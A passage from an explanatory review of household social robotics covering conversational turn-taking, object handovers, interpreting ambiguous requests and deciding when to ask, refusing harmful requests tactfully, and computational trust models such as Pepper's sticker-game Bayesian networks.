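Neither mall study counted the delay before the speech recogniser produced its text, so visitors probably waited a little longer than these figures. Twenty of the 251 prefaces went wrong. For example, when one visitor asked where UNIQLO was, the robot replied, "Are you looking for something?" Thirty people rated each version, and the ratings didn't differ significantly between versions.

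Fillers are riskier at home than in a mall. If the mother asks the robot to take the plate and it says "yeah" while it works out what she means, she may take that as a promise. "Well…" would be no better, because people often begin refusals that way. The robot could instead look towards the end of the table she waved at, which would fill the time without committing it to anything.

### Speech models that listen while they talk

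Full-duplex speech models can listen while they speak, as people do. They need this ability because overlapping speech is common and mostly friendly. Levinson and Torreira analysed about 38 hours of American telephone calls and found overlap in 30% of speaker changes, although two people were talking at once only 3.8% of the time. In a sample of 200 overlaps, 73% involved a listener response such as "mm-hm" or "right". A robot that stopped talking at every sound would often stop for people who were encouraging it to continue.

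By 2026 the best of these models were faster than the robots in the mall. *DuplexSLA* (2026) reports a delay of about 0.3 seconds at an average accuracy of 94%. In another test, its model handled 98% of listener responses correctly, while no competing system exceeded 40%. The paper also reports that open-source duplex models failed badly on pauses within a turn unless specifically trained on them, so a model evidently doesn't learn to wait just by being able to listen while talking.

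A robot that is interrupted must similarly decide when it has heard enough to respond. *HiThink Turn* (2026) describes a system that could react as soon as it recognised an attempt to interrupt, without waiting for the complete request. This raised its success rate from 89% to 98% and cut its average decision time from 3.4 seconds to 1.3. The test was part of Full-Duplex-Bench, which uses recorded or synthetic speech. The benchmark's newer version, described in *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), also tests how a model that is speaking handles two situations common at a dinner table: someone else talking to the user, and a voice in the background.

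### How an iCub learned to take turns

All these systems learned from other people's conversations. Broz and colleagues instead had their iCub learn turn-taking from its own games of peek-a-boo and drumming. The robot stored its history as a collection of experiences, each containing two seconds of readings from its sensors and joints, the action it was taking and the reward. To choose its next action, it searched for the past experience most like the present one. For each pair of readings, X and Y, it calculated a distance:

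d(X, Y) = H(X | Y) + H(Y | X)

H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains about X given Y, so the distance is zero if each reading completely determines the other. The robot added up the distances for all its readings. It then favoured actions that had earned high rewards in similar experiences, but sometimes tried other actions.

The robot received rewards for gaze, drumming and peek-a-boo. It received the peek-a-boo reward only if the person's face disappeared for 0.5 to 2.5 seconds while the robot's own face was uncovered. A shorter disappearance was probably a camera error, and a longer one probably meant the person had left or looked away. The robot also lost half a point if it hid its face while the person was drumming, because that looked inattentive.

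Broz and colleagues calculated the turn-taking rewards from the last four seconds, the last second, or not at all. They ran five trials of each version, each lasting up to ten minutes, and counted a game as learned after three consecutive turns.

| Memory used for the turn-taking rewards | Learned peek-a-boo | Learned drumming |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 1 second | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
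| None | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Peek-a-boo needs only a short, regular sequence of actions, and the robot could learn it from a person's gaze alone. A turn of drumming can contain any number of beats, so the robot has to notice when one player stops and the other starts. A four-second memory usually included at least one such change, while a one-second memory often didn't. With the shorter memory, the robot took about three minutes longer on average in the trials where it learned drumming.

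The result in the bottom row is hard to interpret because the robot couldn't earn any turn-taking reward without short-term memory, so the experiment removed both at once. It shows that gaze alone didn't teach drumming, but not whether the missing memory or the missing reward caused the failure. The comparison between one and four seconds is cleaner, but with five trials each, a difference of one success means little. The robot also learned only to alternate with its partner. The experiment didn't require it to predict the end of a turn to within a fifth of a second.

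### Handing over a bowl

Physical actions need the same coordination, and a robot often replies by moving. In an experiment Breazeal describes, people directed the robot Leonardo to switch on a series of buttons. Leonardo watched what the person was doing, nodded briefly when a step was complete, and looked back at the person after pressing a button itself. These signals made the joint task more efficient and helped the pair recover from misunderstandings.

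The cost comparison that Raux and Eskenazi used for speech also suits a handover. When the robot passes someone a bowl, it must decide when to let go. If it lets go too early, the bowl falls, and if it holds on too long, the two of them have a brief tug-of-war. It should release the bowl once the probability that the person has a firm hold exceeds

C(drop) / (C(drop) + C(tug))

When a robot hands someone a bowl of hot soup, it should be 98% sure the person is ready before letting go, if dropping the bowl is 50 times as bad as holding on too long and making the person tug. With a napkin, the two mistakes are about equally bad, so 50% is enough. A robot that learned when to let go from handing over napkins would therefore be dangerous with soup. A steady pull on the object is good evidence that the person is ready, and so is the person having stopped talking to someone else and looking at the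 bowl.

When a robot and a person reach for the same serving spoon, the situation is like two people starting to speak at once. In conversation, one of them normally stops within a few syllables. The robot can do the same by slowing its hand and drawing it back a little, which shows the person that they can take the spoon. If the robot merely freezes, the person may politely freeze too, and then both may start again together. After giving way, the robot should wait until the person has finished with the spoon. It should not give way every time a hand moves, however, because then it would never get to serve the food.

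The robot can also start acting safely before a request is finished. When it hears "Could you take that…", it can turn and move towards the far end of the table while it listens for the rest, much as Skantze and Irfan's robot prepared replies it might never use. It should delay only the grasp, because that is the part the child will mind.

### Several people at once

When more than one person is present, the robot must also work out whether anyone is talking to it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (2026) divides this problem into predicting whom a remark addresses, whether the speaker will change and who will speak next. At dinner, "Are you done with that?" may be meant for a child, so a robot that only detects when people finish speaking could wrongly answer in the one-second silence that follows, even if its detection is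 perfect.

*Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (Lala, Muthukumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes one solution, demonstrated at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka. An android called ERICA talked with two seated visitors. One microphone array stood between them, and software separated their voices so that ERICA could follow both even if they spoke at the same time. ERICA used a projection model to decide when to take its turn.

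The demonstration was a proof of concept with a simplified task. The visitors stayed in fixed seats, and in the first part ERICA invited them to speak one at a time. At a family meal, people move about and nobody directs the conversation. Skantze and Irfan, who used a general model trained on ordinary conversations, noted in 2025 that no such model yet existed for groups.

### Slow talkers, children and other cultures

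Training a projection model with noise makes its predictions less sensitive to noise. In Inoue and colleagues' tests on travel conversations, loud background noise raised an ordinary model's prediction error from 2.37 to 3.17, but it raised the noise-trained model's error only from 2.48 to 2.62. In the mall, though, the noise-trained model made only about half of the decisions to speak, and the robot fell back on the cloud recogniser for the rest.

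A robot that has learned from adults what a delay means may misread children. Levinson and Torreira report that five-year-olds still take around a second to answer. If the robot asks a five-year-old, "Can I take your plate?", and hears nothing for a second, it might conclude that the child is reluctant, when the child may just be putting a sentence together. It would be worse for the robot to stop waiting and take the plate, because it would be treating a slow answer as consent.

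Response times also differ between cultures, though less than the cultures' reputations suggest. In the ten-language study, average response times to yes-or-no questions ranged from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish, and most of the variation was within a quarter of a second of the overall average. But for Garrwa, an Aboriginal Australian language, *Expanded transition spaces* reports an average of 750 milliseconds between question and answer, so a pause that suggests a refusal in English is ordinary in Garrwa. A robot's handling of overlapping speech may be harder to transfer between languages than its handling of silence. *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026), which adapts Full-Duplex-Bench to French, expects pause handling to depend only weakly on language, listener responses to depend on it more, and interruptions most, since the model has to understand what the interrupting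 person is saying.

Nationality is a poor guide to any one person, however. In Levinson and Torreira's table of earlier studies, the average gap between turns in Dutch is −78 milliseconds in one study, meaning that speakers typically overlapped, and +108 in another. That difference is larger than many of the differences between languages. The robot would do better to learn how long each member of the family pauses.

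The robot's own interruptions can distort its estimate of how long someone pauses. Suppose the grandfather's pauses average 800 milliseconds and the robot speaks after 700. It cuts off his longer pauses, so it never observes their full length. If it averages only the pauses he completes, it will estimate about 300 milliseconds and perhaps shorten its threshold. To avoid this, it should divide all the time it spent waiting during his pauses, including those it cut short, by the number he completed, which brings the estimate back to 800. It also has to know which silences it interrupted, and it may need him to say, "I wasn't finished."

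## Interpreting ambiguous speech and deciding when to ask

Even if the robot waits the right amount of time after "Could you take that?", it may not be able to tell what the mother wants. "That" could be the empty serving bowl or the child's plate. The sentence is grammatically a question about what the robot can do, but she almost certainly means it as a request. She hasn't said whether the item should go to the sink, the fridge or her own end of the table. If a visiting cousin had spoken instead, the robot might also need to determine whether the cousin had the right to have the child's plate cleared.

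A robot doesn't need to ask about every gap in an instruction. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) counts an instruction as ambiguous only if some step leaves the robot a choice and choosing wrongly could harm or annoy someone. It sorts ambiguous kitchen instructions by the knowledge that would settle them. If the answer depends on a person's preference, such as which of two mugs to use, the robot should ask every time. If common sense settles it, the robot should seldom ask. Hearing "Shall I wash the vegetables?" before every salad would be annoying, and a person who likes them unwashed can say so. An obvious question is more forgivable when safety is at stake. At the dinner table, the robot can use common sense to work out that a dirty bowl goes in the sink, but not always to work out whether the mother meant the bowl.

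### How a robot connects words with things

Taniguchi and colleagues describe two ways to learn what a word means. A learner can connect the word with what it sees and touches, which earlier researchers named "sensorimotor toil", or get the meaning from other words, which they named "symbolic theft". A pre-trained robot has learned most of its vocabulary the second way, so it already knows what a bowl is when it arrives in a home. But it can't have read that this family calls its long blue serving dish "the boat", so it has to learn that by interacting with them.

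In joint attention, two parties attend to the same thing and each knows that the other does. This narrows down what a new word could mean. A toddler who hears a new word while playing with a spoon will often look up to see what the speaker is looking at. The speaker also needs to know what the learner is attending to. In Thomaz's experiment, people taught the robot Leonardo fewer wrong names when it showed them what it was attending to. However, Leonardo only had to learn the names of coloured buttons, and a dinner table has far more things that a robot could confuse.

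Repeated exposure helps a robot learn what a word refers to when nobody is pointing or looking at the object. Suppose the blue dish is in view on all 5 occasions when someone says "the boat", and on 2 of 10 comparable occasions when nobody does. The difference between those rates is 0.8. This is ΔP, the measure used earlier to distinguish the child's laughter from the newsreader's smile. The water jug is in view on 4 of the 5 occasions and 8 of the 10, so its ΔP is 0. The method can fail when people talk about things that aren't there, such as when someone asks "Where's the boat?" because the dish is missing.

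A caregiver's response can also give a word its meaning. *A Human-Robot Mutual Learning System with Affect-Grounded Language Acquisition* (Markelius, Sjöberg and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a simulated version of the robot Reachy, which babbled when it was thirsty, hungry or curious. At first it chose words such as "nana" and "wada" at random. If the person handed it the object that met its need, the word received +1 and became more likely the next time that need arose. Otherwise the word received −1. "Nana" therefore comes to mean a drink only because people keep responding to it with one. Some participants worked this out and deliberately matched particular objects to particular words.

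Six adults tried the system for about ten minutes each. For three of them, Reachy made a different happy gesture for each need, and for the other three it chose gestures at random. It earned a higher average reward with the consistent gestures, but it didn't learn a reliable vocabulary in either group. With three people per group, the difference could easily be chance. Reachy was also learning to ask for things, whereas a dinner robot mostly has to understand other people's requests.

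### When a question is really a request

Understanding each word in "Could you take that?" isn't enough to recognize it as a request. Briggs, Williams and Scheutz (2017) found that people tend to phrase instructions to robots indirectly, especially in settings with strong social conventions. They built a system that could interpret all the indirect forms in their experiments.

Williams, Thames and colleagues (2018) studied whether robots could manage without handling indirect requests as a human would. According to IEEE Spectrum's *How Not to Order Water From a Robot Waiter*, 49 people interacted with a robot in several scenarios, including a pretend restaurant. Researchers controlled the robot from a nearby room and kept it from handling indirect requests in this way. The conversations became comical. If a customer asks such a waiter whether it could bring some water, it may answer that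 it could without recognizing the question as a request.

A fixed rule that turns every "could you" into an order would also lead the robot to misinterpret some questions. *Reasoning Requirements for Indirect Speech Act Interpretation* describes what a listener must infer about the speaker's beliefs and intentions before treating a sentence as indirect. If the mother already knows that the robot can carry a bowl, she has no reason to ask about its abilities, so she probably wants the bowl moved. If the robot's gripper came back from repair that afternoon, she may be asking whether it can carry the bowl.

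Some requests don't mention an action. *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot system for responding to remarks such as "I'm thirsty". The robot has to explore an unfamiliar place and work out which objects there would help, such as a cup or a drink.

### What a cooperative speaker would have said

A listener can learn from what a speaker leaves out. If the mother wants the robot to take a plate with food still on it, she will probably explain, perhaps by adding "she's had enough". If she wants it to take an empty bowl, "that" will do. Her brevity is therefore evidence for the bowl. Bayes' rule shows how much:

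P(meaning | words) = P(words | meaning) × P(meaning) / P(words)

Suppose that before she speaks, the robot estimates a 60% chance that she wants the bowl moved and a 40% chance that she wants the plate moved.

| What she wants moved | Probability before she speaks | Chance that she would say only "that" | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bowl | 60% | 50% | 0.30 | 88% |
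| The plate | 40% | 10% | 0.04 | 12% |

Dividing each product by their total, 0.34, gives the last column. The robot handles further cues the same way. If she is three times as likely to glance towards the bowl when she means it as when she doesn't, a glance raises the robot's confidence to 96%.

The calculation depends on how well the robot knows the speaker. A grandfather who calls everything "that" is equally likely to use the word for either object, so hearing it leaves the probability at 60%. If the robot assumes he speaks as carefully as the mother, it will be much too confident.

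### When to ask

If the robot acts with probability *p* of being right, and a mistake costs C, its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × C. If a question costs *c* and always gets the right answer, the robot should act when

*p* ≥ 1 − *c* / C

If a mistake is 10 times as bad as asking a question, the robot should act only when it is at least 90% sure. If a mistake is 100 times as bad, it should be at least 99% sure. At 88%, the dinner robot should ask, "The bowl?" After the mother's glance, it is 96% sure and can take the bowl without asking. If one of the possible meanings involved giving the child a bottle of pills, 96% wouldn't be nearly enough.

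A robot usually does better to ask about ambiguous speech than to guess. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, point out that asking a question is probably much less trouble than correcting a wrong physical action. An automated telephone menu, by contrast, can save time by guessing.

People don't always answer correctly, however. If the robot would still be wrong with probability *r* after asking, the threshold falls to 1 − *c*/C − *r*. With *r* at 5%, it falls from 90% to 85% for the less serious mistake and from 99% to 94% for the more serious one. The threshold falls because one question offers limited protection. The more serious mistake is still just as harmful, so the robot may do better to leave the object alone or check with someone else.

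### How KnowNo turns doubt into a question

The rule needs a probability that the robot can trust, but language models often give high probabilities to wrong answers. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in *Robots That Ask For Help* with a system called KnowNo. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, then suggests four possible next steps. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". It then presents all five to the model as a lettered multiple-choice question and uses the probability the model gives each letter as that option's confidence score.

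KnowNo uses these scores to decide which options the robot should consider. The researchers collected 400 scenes for which they knew the right answer and recorded the model's confidence in that answer, and the system uses these records to calculate a cut-off that the right answer usually reaches. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option at or above the cut-off, and these options form its prediction set. The robot carries out the option if only one remains and asks the person to choose if there are several.

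Suppose that in nine scenes the model's confidence in the right answer was 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. For a target of 80%, the cut-off is the score in position (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, counting from the highest and rounding up if necessary, which is 0.30. If the model now gives the bowl 0.55, the plate 0.35 and a glass 0.10, the robot asks, "The bowl or the plate?" If it gives the bowl 0.75 and the plate 0.20, the robot takes the bowl.

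As long as new scenes resemble the old ones, the prediction set will contain the right answer at least 80% of the time. Statisticians call the method conformal prediction. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence scores are poor, but the robot then has to ask more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the robot needed help in 86% of scenes, up from 67%.

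In an office kitchen, a real robot using KnowNo completed 76% of its tasks and asked for help in 67%. Without help, it completed 51%. A simpler method that added up the model's raw probabilities did about as well but asked for help in 81% of tasks. KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time, meeting the researchers' target of at least 85%. The task completion rate was lower because the robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

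A robot could average 90% across all scenes by being right about every spoon and wrong about every bottle of pills, provided that pills seldom came up, so the average doesn't mean it is 90% sure each time it acts. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends calibrating decisions separately if their failures have different costs. A household robot could then have a loose cut-off for napkins and a strict one for medicine. But it would need labelled examples of both, which few families would spend an evening providing. Labelling 400 scenes took the KnowNo researchers about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

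### Household instructions in 2025 and 2026

Robots that learn to act from pre-trained models don't automatically learn to ask for clarification. According to *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025), most vision-language-action systems assume that instructions are clear. If someone says "Give me the mug" and there are several mugs on the table, such a robot is likely to pick one arbitrarily or fail.

Ivanova and colleagues wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions with the help of language models, and tested KnowNo and similar methods on 800 examples from the collection. In one pair, the clear instruction asked for coffee in a ceramic mug, and the ambiguous one asked for it in "a mug" when there was also a glass one. Most of the methods would have made a robot ask about nearly everything or nearly nothing, and their prediction sets rarely matched the real alternatives. Asking the model to label its own answer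 "certain" or "uncertain" often worked better. The newest models in the test were GPT-4 and Llama 3, so the scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Ivanova and colleagues attribute the poor results to the models' tendency to put far more probability on their first choice than on any other, which builders can also check for in newer models.

Another approach is to train the robot to ask. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a simulated robot had to fetch a particular object, such as one of several cups, after an instruction that didn't specify which one. The robot could explore the home and ask yes-or-no questions about an object's appearance, size or location. During training, a language model with full information about the home judged which questions were useful.

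| What the robot received rewards for | Success in new homes | Success in new homes with harder ambiguities |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 0% | 0% |
| Intermediate steps, such as picking up the right cup | 34.9% | 16.5% |
| Finishing, intermediate steps and useful questions | 89.8% | 65.2% |

Rewarding good results was not enough to teach the robot to ask good questions. In new homes, even the best version asked 2.6 times as many questions as it needed. When the researchers allowed more questions before applying a penalty, the robot succeeded more often. Asking was easier in the simulation than it would be in a real home, because the simulated user always had a specific target object and answered every question, however many the robot asked.

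Sometimes a robot understands a request but can't carry it out. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, built a system that distinguishes such cases from unclear requests. It generates ten possible movements, predicts their results and describes them in words. A model uses the possible meanings of the request to narrow down a list of these descriptions plus "none of the above". If only one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control and show it what to do.

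Considering the possible intentions separately makes the model less overconfident. Suppose someone tells the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten candidate movements would put it in the right-hand hole. Without this step, the model tends to approve one of them, although the person may be left-handed. Prompting the model to reason step by step had the opposite problem, because it then classified nearly every instruction as ambiguous and the robot asked almost every time. In tests on a real arm, clarifying questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15% over a similar system that didn't ask. But each task had only 20 ambiguous trials and two places to put the object.

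Many household requests have more than two possible meanings. *CLARA* (2026) proposes a chatbot that asks targeted questions about a goal such as "clean this room" until it has a specific picture of the result the person wants.

### What a question costs

Ivanova and colleagues cite figures suggesting that clarifications make up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of conversations in which one person instructs another. KnowNo's kitchen robot needed help with 67% of its tasks. The figures aren't directly comparable, and KnowNo's researchers chose many of the tasks for their ambiguity, but most families would tire of a robot that asked this often.

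Questions also become more of a burden as the evening goes on. If the first question's burden is 1, the tenth's is 3, and the harm of a mistake is 10 on the same scale, the confidence the robot needs to act without asking falls from 90% to 70%. The robot should then guess more often about bowls but still ask about medicine. Ramrakhya and colleagues suggest letting people choose how many questions they will put up with, since some would accept more mistakes in return for fewer interruptions.

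A robot can avoid some questions by remembering earlier answers. *PARAssist* (2026) describes one system that fills in a person's preferences from past conversations and another that infers what someone wants from the objects they have just handled. The remaining questions should be easy to answer. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) criticises KnowNo for assuming that people always answer correctly and for ignoring how hard its questions are to answer. For example, a person can answer "The bowl?" with a nod, which takes less concentration than choosing from a spoken list of four options.

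Other people at the table hear the question too. If the robot asks the mother whether the child has had enough pasta, it may restart an argument that the mother has just ended. It could avoid this by holding its hand near the bowl and looking at her.

### When asking suggests a willingness to act

A clarifying question can also imply that the robot is willing to do what someone asked. If the older brother says, "Give her that," and the robot replies, "The red pills or the white ones?", everyone will reasonably conclude that it would hand over one or the other. Robots can make this mistake because many dialogue systems ask for clarification as soon as they detect an ambiguity, before checking whether the request is acceptable.

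Jackson and Williams tested the effect in 2019 by showing videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, to 58 people online. The first video presented two computers as important laboratory equipment, and Pepper mentioned that one had been running an experiment all night. Participants then rated whether it would be permissible for the robot to knock one over, and whether the robot would think so. In the next video, a man asked Pepper either to inspect "the computer" or to knock it over. Pepper asked whether he meant the left one or the right one, and participants gave their ratings again.

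Those who had heard the question about knocking over a computer rated the act as more permissible than before, and thought the robot would too. Both ratings rose by about one standard deviation more than in the group that heard the question about inspecting. The data were more than 300 times as likely if the groups really differed as if they didn't. But the groups had also heard different requests, and Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the man's casual request could have changed people's views regardless of what Pepper replied.

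Their next experiment, in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020), kept the request the same. Eighty people watched a man alone in an office ask Pepper to steal the cash box. Pepper either asked whether he meant the green one or the red one, or explained that it could steal neither because stealing was forbidden. People who saw the refusal considered the theft less permissible, the robot more intelligent, and its reply more appropriate.

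This rules out the man's request as the cause of the difference. However, participants gave no ratings before the video, so the experiment can't show whether the question weakened the norm or the refusal strengthened it. Both experiments also measured only what people reported just after watching a short video, so they don't show that anyone became more likely to steal a cash box or that the effect lasted until the next day.

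### How to refuse

The refusal in the cash-box video came from an algorithm that checks every meaning a request could have before the robot replies. For each meaning, the robot simulates the action and tests whether it is possible and whether it breaks a norm the robot has been given or has learned. The robot's reply depends on how many acceptable meanings remain. The table applies this to "Could you give her that?"

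| Acceptable meanings | What the robot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Explains why it can't do any of them | "I can't give her either bottle. They're both medicine." |
| One | States its assumption and acts | "I'll give her the pasta. I can't give her the pills." |
| Two or more | Asks only about those | "The pasta or the bread?" |

When only one acceptable meaning remains, the robot acts on it, even if the person was equally likely to have meant something forbidden. This seems to break the 90% rule, but asking would achieve little because the robot would refuse the forbidden action anyway. At worst, it brings pasta the person didn't want. Jackson and Williams recommend asking for confirmation first if a wrong assumption could have serious consequences. They also admit that assuming the innocent meaning is less convincing when a request has dozens of forbidden meanings and only one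 innocent one.

The algorithm's wording was clumsy, and wording matters. In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) argue that the more serious the violation, the more a refusal can threaten the other person's "face", roughly their wish for others' approval. If the brother tells the robot to take his sister's plate as a joke, "She's still eating" is enough. If he tells it to give her the pills, it should say, "No, those could hurt her."

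Robots may have less freedom than people to choose how politely they respond to a violation. Mott, Smith and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier work with 200 people online and again found support for what they call bounded proportionality. Under this principle, a robot should match its response to the seriousness of the violation, but use only some of the strategies that people use to make their words more or less polite.

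Jackson and Williams also suggested a question that draws attention to the norm, such as "Do you really want me to knock over a computer?" This is gentler than a refusal and gives someone who misspoke a chance to correct themselves, but it implies that the robot might comply if the person said yes. When the robot has already decided not to hand over the pills, it should make that clear before asking what the brother wanted.

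## Learning whom to trust, and how far one is trusted

A clarifying question helps a robot only if the answer is reliable. Suppose the dinner robot asks, "Has she finished?", and the older brother falsely says yes because he wants to upset his sister. The grandfather might give the same wrong answer by mistake because he isn't wearing his glasses. A robot that believes everyone will take the plate in both cases. Believing no one would leave it to check everything itself, and it can't see whether a child is full.

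Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026), in *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, distinguish two estimates a robot can make. Artificial trust is its estimate of how far it can rely on a person or another agent, and natural trust is its estimate of how far a person relies on the robot. The review also draws on an influential account from psychology, in which trust depends on how able, benevolent and honest the other party seems. The grandfather's problem is ability and the brother's is honesty, so the robot should treat them differently. It can still believe the grandfather about anything that doesn't require good eyesight.

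### How children learn to distrust a trickster

Robot builders have borrowed an experiment that the psychologists Vanderbilt, Liu and Heyman published in 2011. Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues describe it in *Would a robot trust you?* (2019). The participants were 90 children, 30 each aged three, four and five. Each child watched a video of an adult looking for a sticker in one of two boxes, with advice from either a helper, who pointed to the correct box, or a tricker, who pointed to the wrong one. The same adviser then told the child where to look for a sticker, and the child decided whether to follow the advice. Only the five-year-olds treated helpers and trickers differently.

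Vanderbilt and colleagues suggested that this was because only the five-year-olds had a mature theory of mind, the ability to attribute to others beliefs and intentions that differ from one's own. A tricker knows where the sticker is and wants the listener to believe something else, so to detect the trick a child has to separate what the adviser believes from what the adviser indicates. A later field study with strangers, *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children*, found a similar age difference. Most five- and six-year-olds refused to leave with a stranger who had given them inaccurate information, and accuracy made less difference to three- and four-year-olds.

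However, younger children may not be simply gullible. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* discusses an experiment in which an adult misled three-year-olds about which of two bowls hid a sticker. They were more likely to keep looking under the empty bowl if the adult pointed to it than if the adult put a marker on it. In a similar experiment, they kept believing false statements but quickly learned to ignore a misplaced arrow. So three-year-olds can learn that a signal is misleading. They may find it harder to doubt speech and pointing, or they may go on trusting the adult and conclude that they misunderstood the arrow.

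### One network for each person

In 2016, Patacchiola and Cangelosi modelled the sticker game with a Bayesian network, which represents how variables influence one another and gives probabilities for each. The network's four nodes can each take the value *a* or *b*, for the two places where the sticker might be.

| Node | What it represents | What influences it |
|---|---|---|
| X_I | Where the informant believes the sticker is | Nothing else in the network |
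| Y_I | Where the informant points | X_I |
| X_R | Where the robot believes the sticker is | Nothing else in the network |
| Y_R | Where the robot looks | X_R and Y_I |

Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues put this model into Pepper, the humanoid from the cash-box video. Pepper recognises people by their faces and keeps a separate network for each one. When Pepper meets someone new, the person sits opposite it, puts a sticker on one of two marked positions and tells the robot where to look. Pepper always follows the advice at this stage and records whether the sticker was there. They do this six times, three with the sticker in each position. After that, Pepper uses the person's network to decide whether to follow their advice.

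Pepper gives a probability of 0.65 to looking in *a* when a helper points there, and the same probability to looking in *b* when a tricker points to *a*. It then looks in the more probable place, so it finds the sticker both times.

A probability of 0.65 seems low for someone who has been right six times out of six. The paper doesn't show the calculation, but the following arithmetic reproduces the figure. The helper pointed to *a* three times, and the sticker was there each time. Adding one imaginary example of each outcome, so that three examples don't produce certainty, gives (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.8. Pepper has no experience of this helper pointing to *a* when the sticker was in *b*, so it uses 0.5 for that case. Before it looks, it considers the two cases equally likely:

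P(look in *a*) = ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.65

Half the calculation therefore concerns something this helper has never done. Even after thousands of honest rounds, the result could not rise above 0.75.

With a mature theory of mind, Pepper records that the tricker believed one thing and indicated another. The researchers also gave Pepper an immature version, which makes it assume that the tricker believed what they indicated. It then ends up with the same probabilities for the tricker as for the helper, so it falls for the next trick, as the younger children did.

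To summarise how much Pepper trusts someone, the researchers calculate the probability, *p*, that the person would give correct advice if the sticker were in *a*. It is 0.62 for the helper and 0.38 for the tricker. Networks built from 10,000 helpful or 10,000 misleading episodes gave limits of 0.75 and 0.25, which the researchers rescaled to +1 and −1:

T = 2 × (*p* − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) − 1

The helper's trust score is 2 × 0.37 / 0.5 − 1 = +0.48, and the tricker's is 2 × 0.13 / 0.5 − 1 = −0.48. A perfect record over six rounds gives a score of less than half the maximum because six rounds are not much evidence. With an immature theory of mind, Pepper also gives the tricker +0.48.

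### First impressions of strangers

When a new babysitter arrives, the robot has no network for her. Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues' system creates one from the robot's memories of other people. It first calculates how important each memory is:

*v* = |I − H| / (Δt + 1)

I is how surprising the episode was, measured as −log₂ of its probability. H is the average surprise across all episodes with that person, and Δt is the time since the episode. The system forgets memories with a *v* of 0.005 or less. It keeps one copy of a memory if *v* is at most 0.3, two if *v* is at most 0.6, and three if *v* is higher.

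Suppose an aunt has given the robot nine honest answers and one false one. If the robot classifies episodes only as honest or false, the false answer has a surprise of 3.32, each honest one has 0.15, and the average is 0.47. Five time steps after an answer, *v* is 0.48 if the answer was false and 0.05 if it was honest, so the robot keeps two copies of the false answer and one of the honest answer. It would forget the honest answer after about 63 time steps and the false one after about 570.

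The system then samples five memories and adds a mirror image of each, with the sticker in the other position, so that the newcomer's network doesn't favour one side. This gives ten episodes, a number the researchers chose because fewer would make the robot gullible and more would make its first impression too hard to change.

They tested the system with simulated robots that had each met eight people, in mixes ranging from all helpers to all trickers. Robots tended to trust a stranger if they had mostly met helpers and to distrust one if they had mostly met trickers. The researchers compare this to the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson's theory that infants learn from the care they receive whether the world is dependable.

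In a home, this means that the robot judges a newcomer by how other people have behaved. If two brothers have spent months teasing the robot, it may distrust the babysitter before she has said anything. If all ten borrowed episodes are bad, she must give ten truthful answers to reach a neutral score and an eleventh before the robot trusts her. Until then, it might ignore her warning that a pan is hot. Drawing only on memories of similar people would replace this general suspicion with a prejudice against a group if "similar" meant the same age or accent.

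It would be better for the robot to give strangers a neutral score at first and ask them a few questions whose answers it can check. For example, it could ask the babysitter which cupboard the napkins are in. Heeding a warning should also require much less trust than accepting permission to do something risky, because heeding a false warning usually does little harm.

### Honest mistakes and changes of behaviour

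The Pepper experiment reproduces how children behave before and after theory of mind matures, but not how it matures. The programmer chooses the mature or immature version, and experience cannot turn one into the other. To develop a mature theory of mind, a robot would have to discover from people's behaviour that what they say can differ from what they believe.

The mature version would also misjudge the grandfather. It assumes that anyone who points to the wrong place knew the right one, so it would record his honest mistake as a trick. Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues say that estimating the informant's belief lets the robot tell deception from error, but their experiment didn't test this because every informant was instructed either to help or to trick. To tell the two apart, the robot needs evidence of what the person could have known. For example, the grandfather probably made a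 mistake if his glasses are on the sideboard, while the brother probably didn't if he was looking straight at the plate.

The informants' behaviour never changed, either. *The collaborative mind* (Vinanzi, Cangelosi and Goerick, 2021) simulated less consistent partners. In the game, a person and a robot arm build a line from four coloured blocks, taking them alternately from the left and right of a table. If the robot trusts the person, it hands over the blocks it expects them to need next. If it doesn't, it checks for mistakes and takes over when it finds one. The results table shows how often the pair built a correct line over 100 rounds.

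| Simulated partner | Robot without a trust model | Robot with a trust model |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 0% | 97% |
| Right for 50 rounds, then wrong for 50 | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong for 50 rounds, then right for 50 | 50% | 97% |
| Right 20% of the time, in random order | 20% | 95% |
| Right 50% of the time, in random order | 50% | 66% |
| Right 80% of the time, in random order | 80% | 80% |

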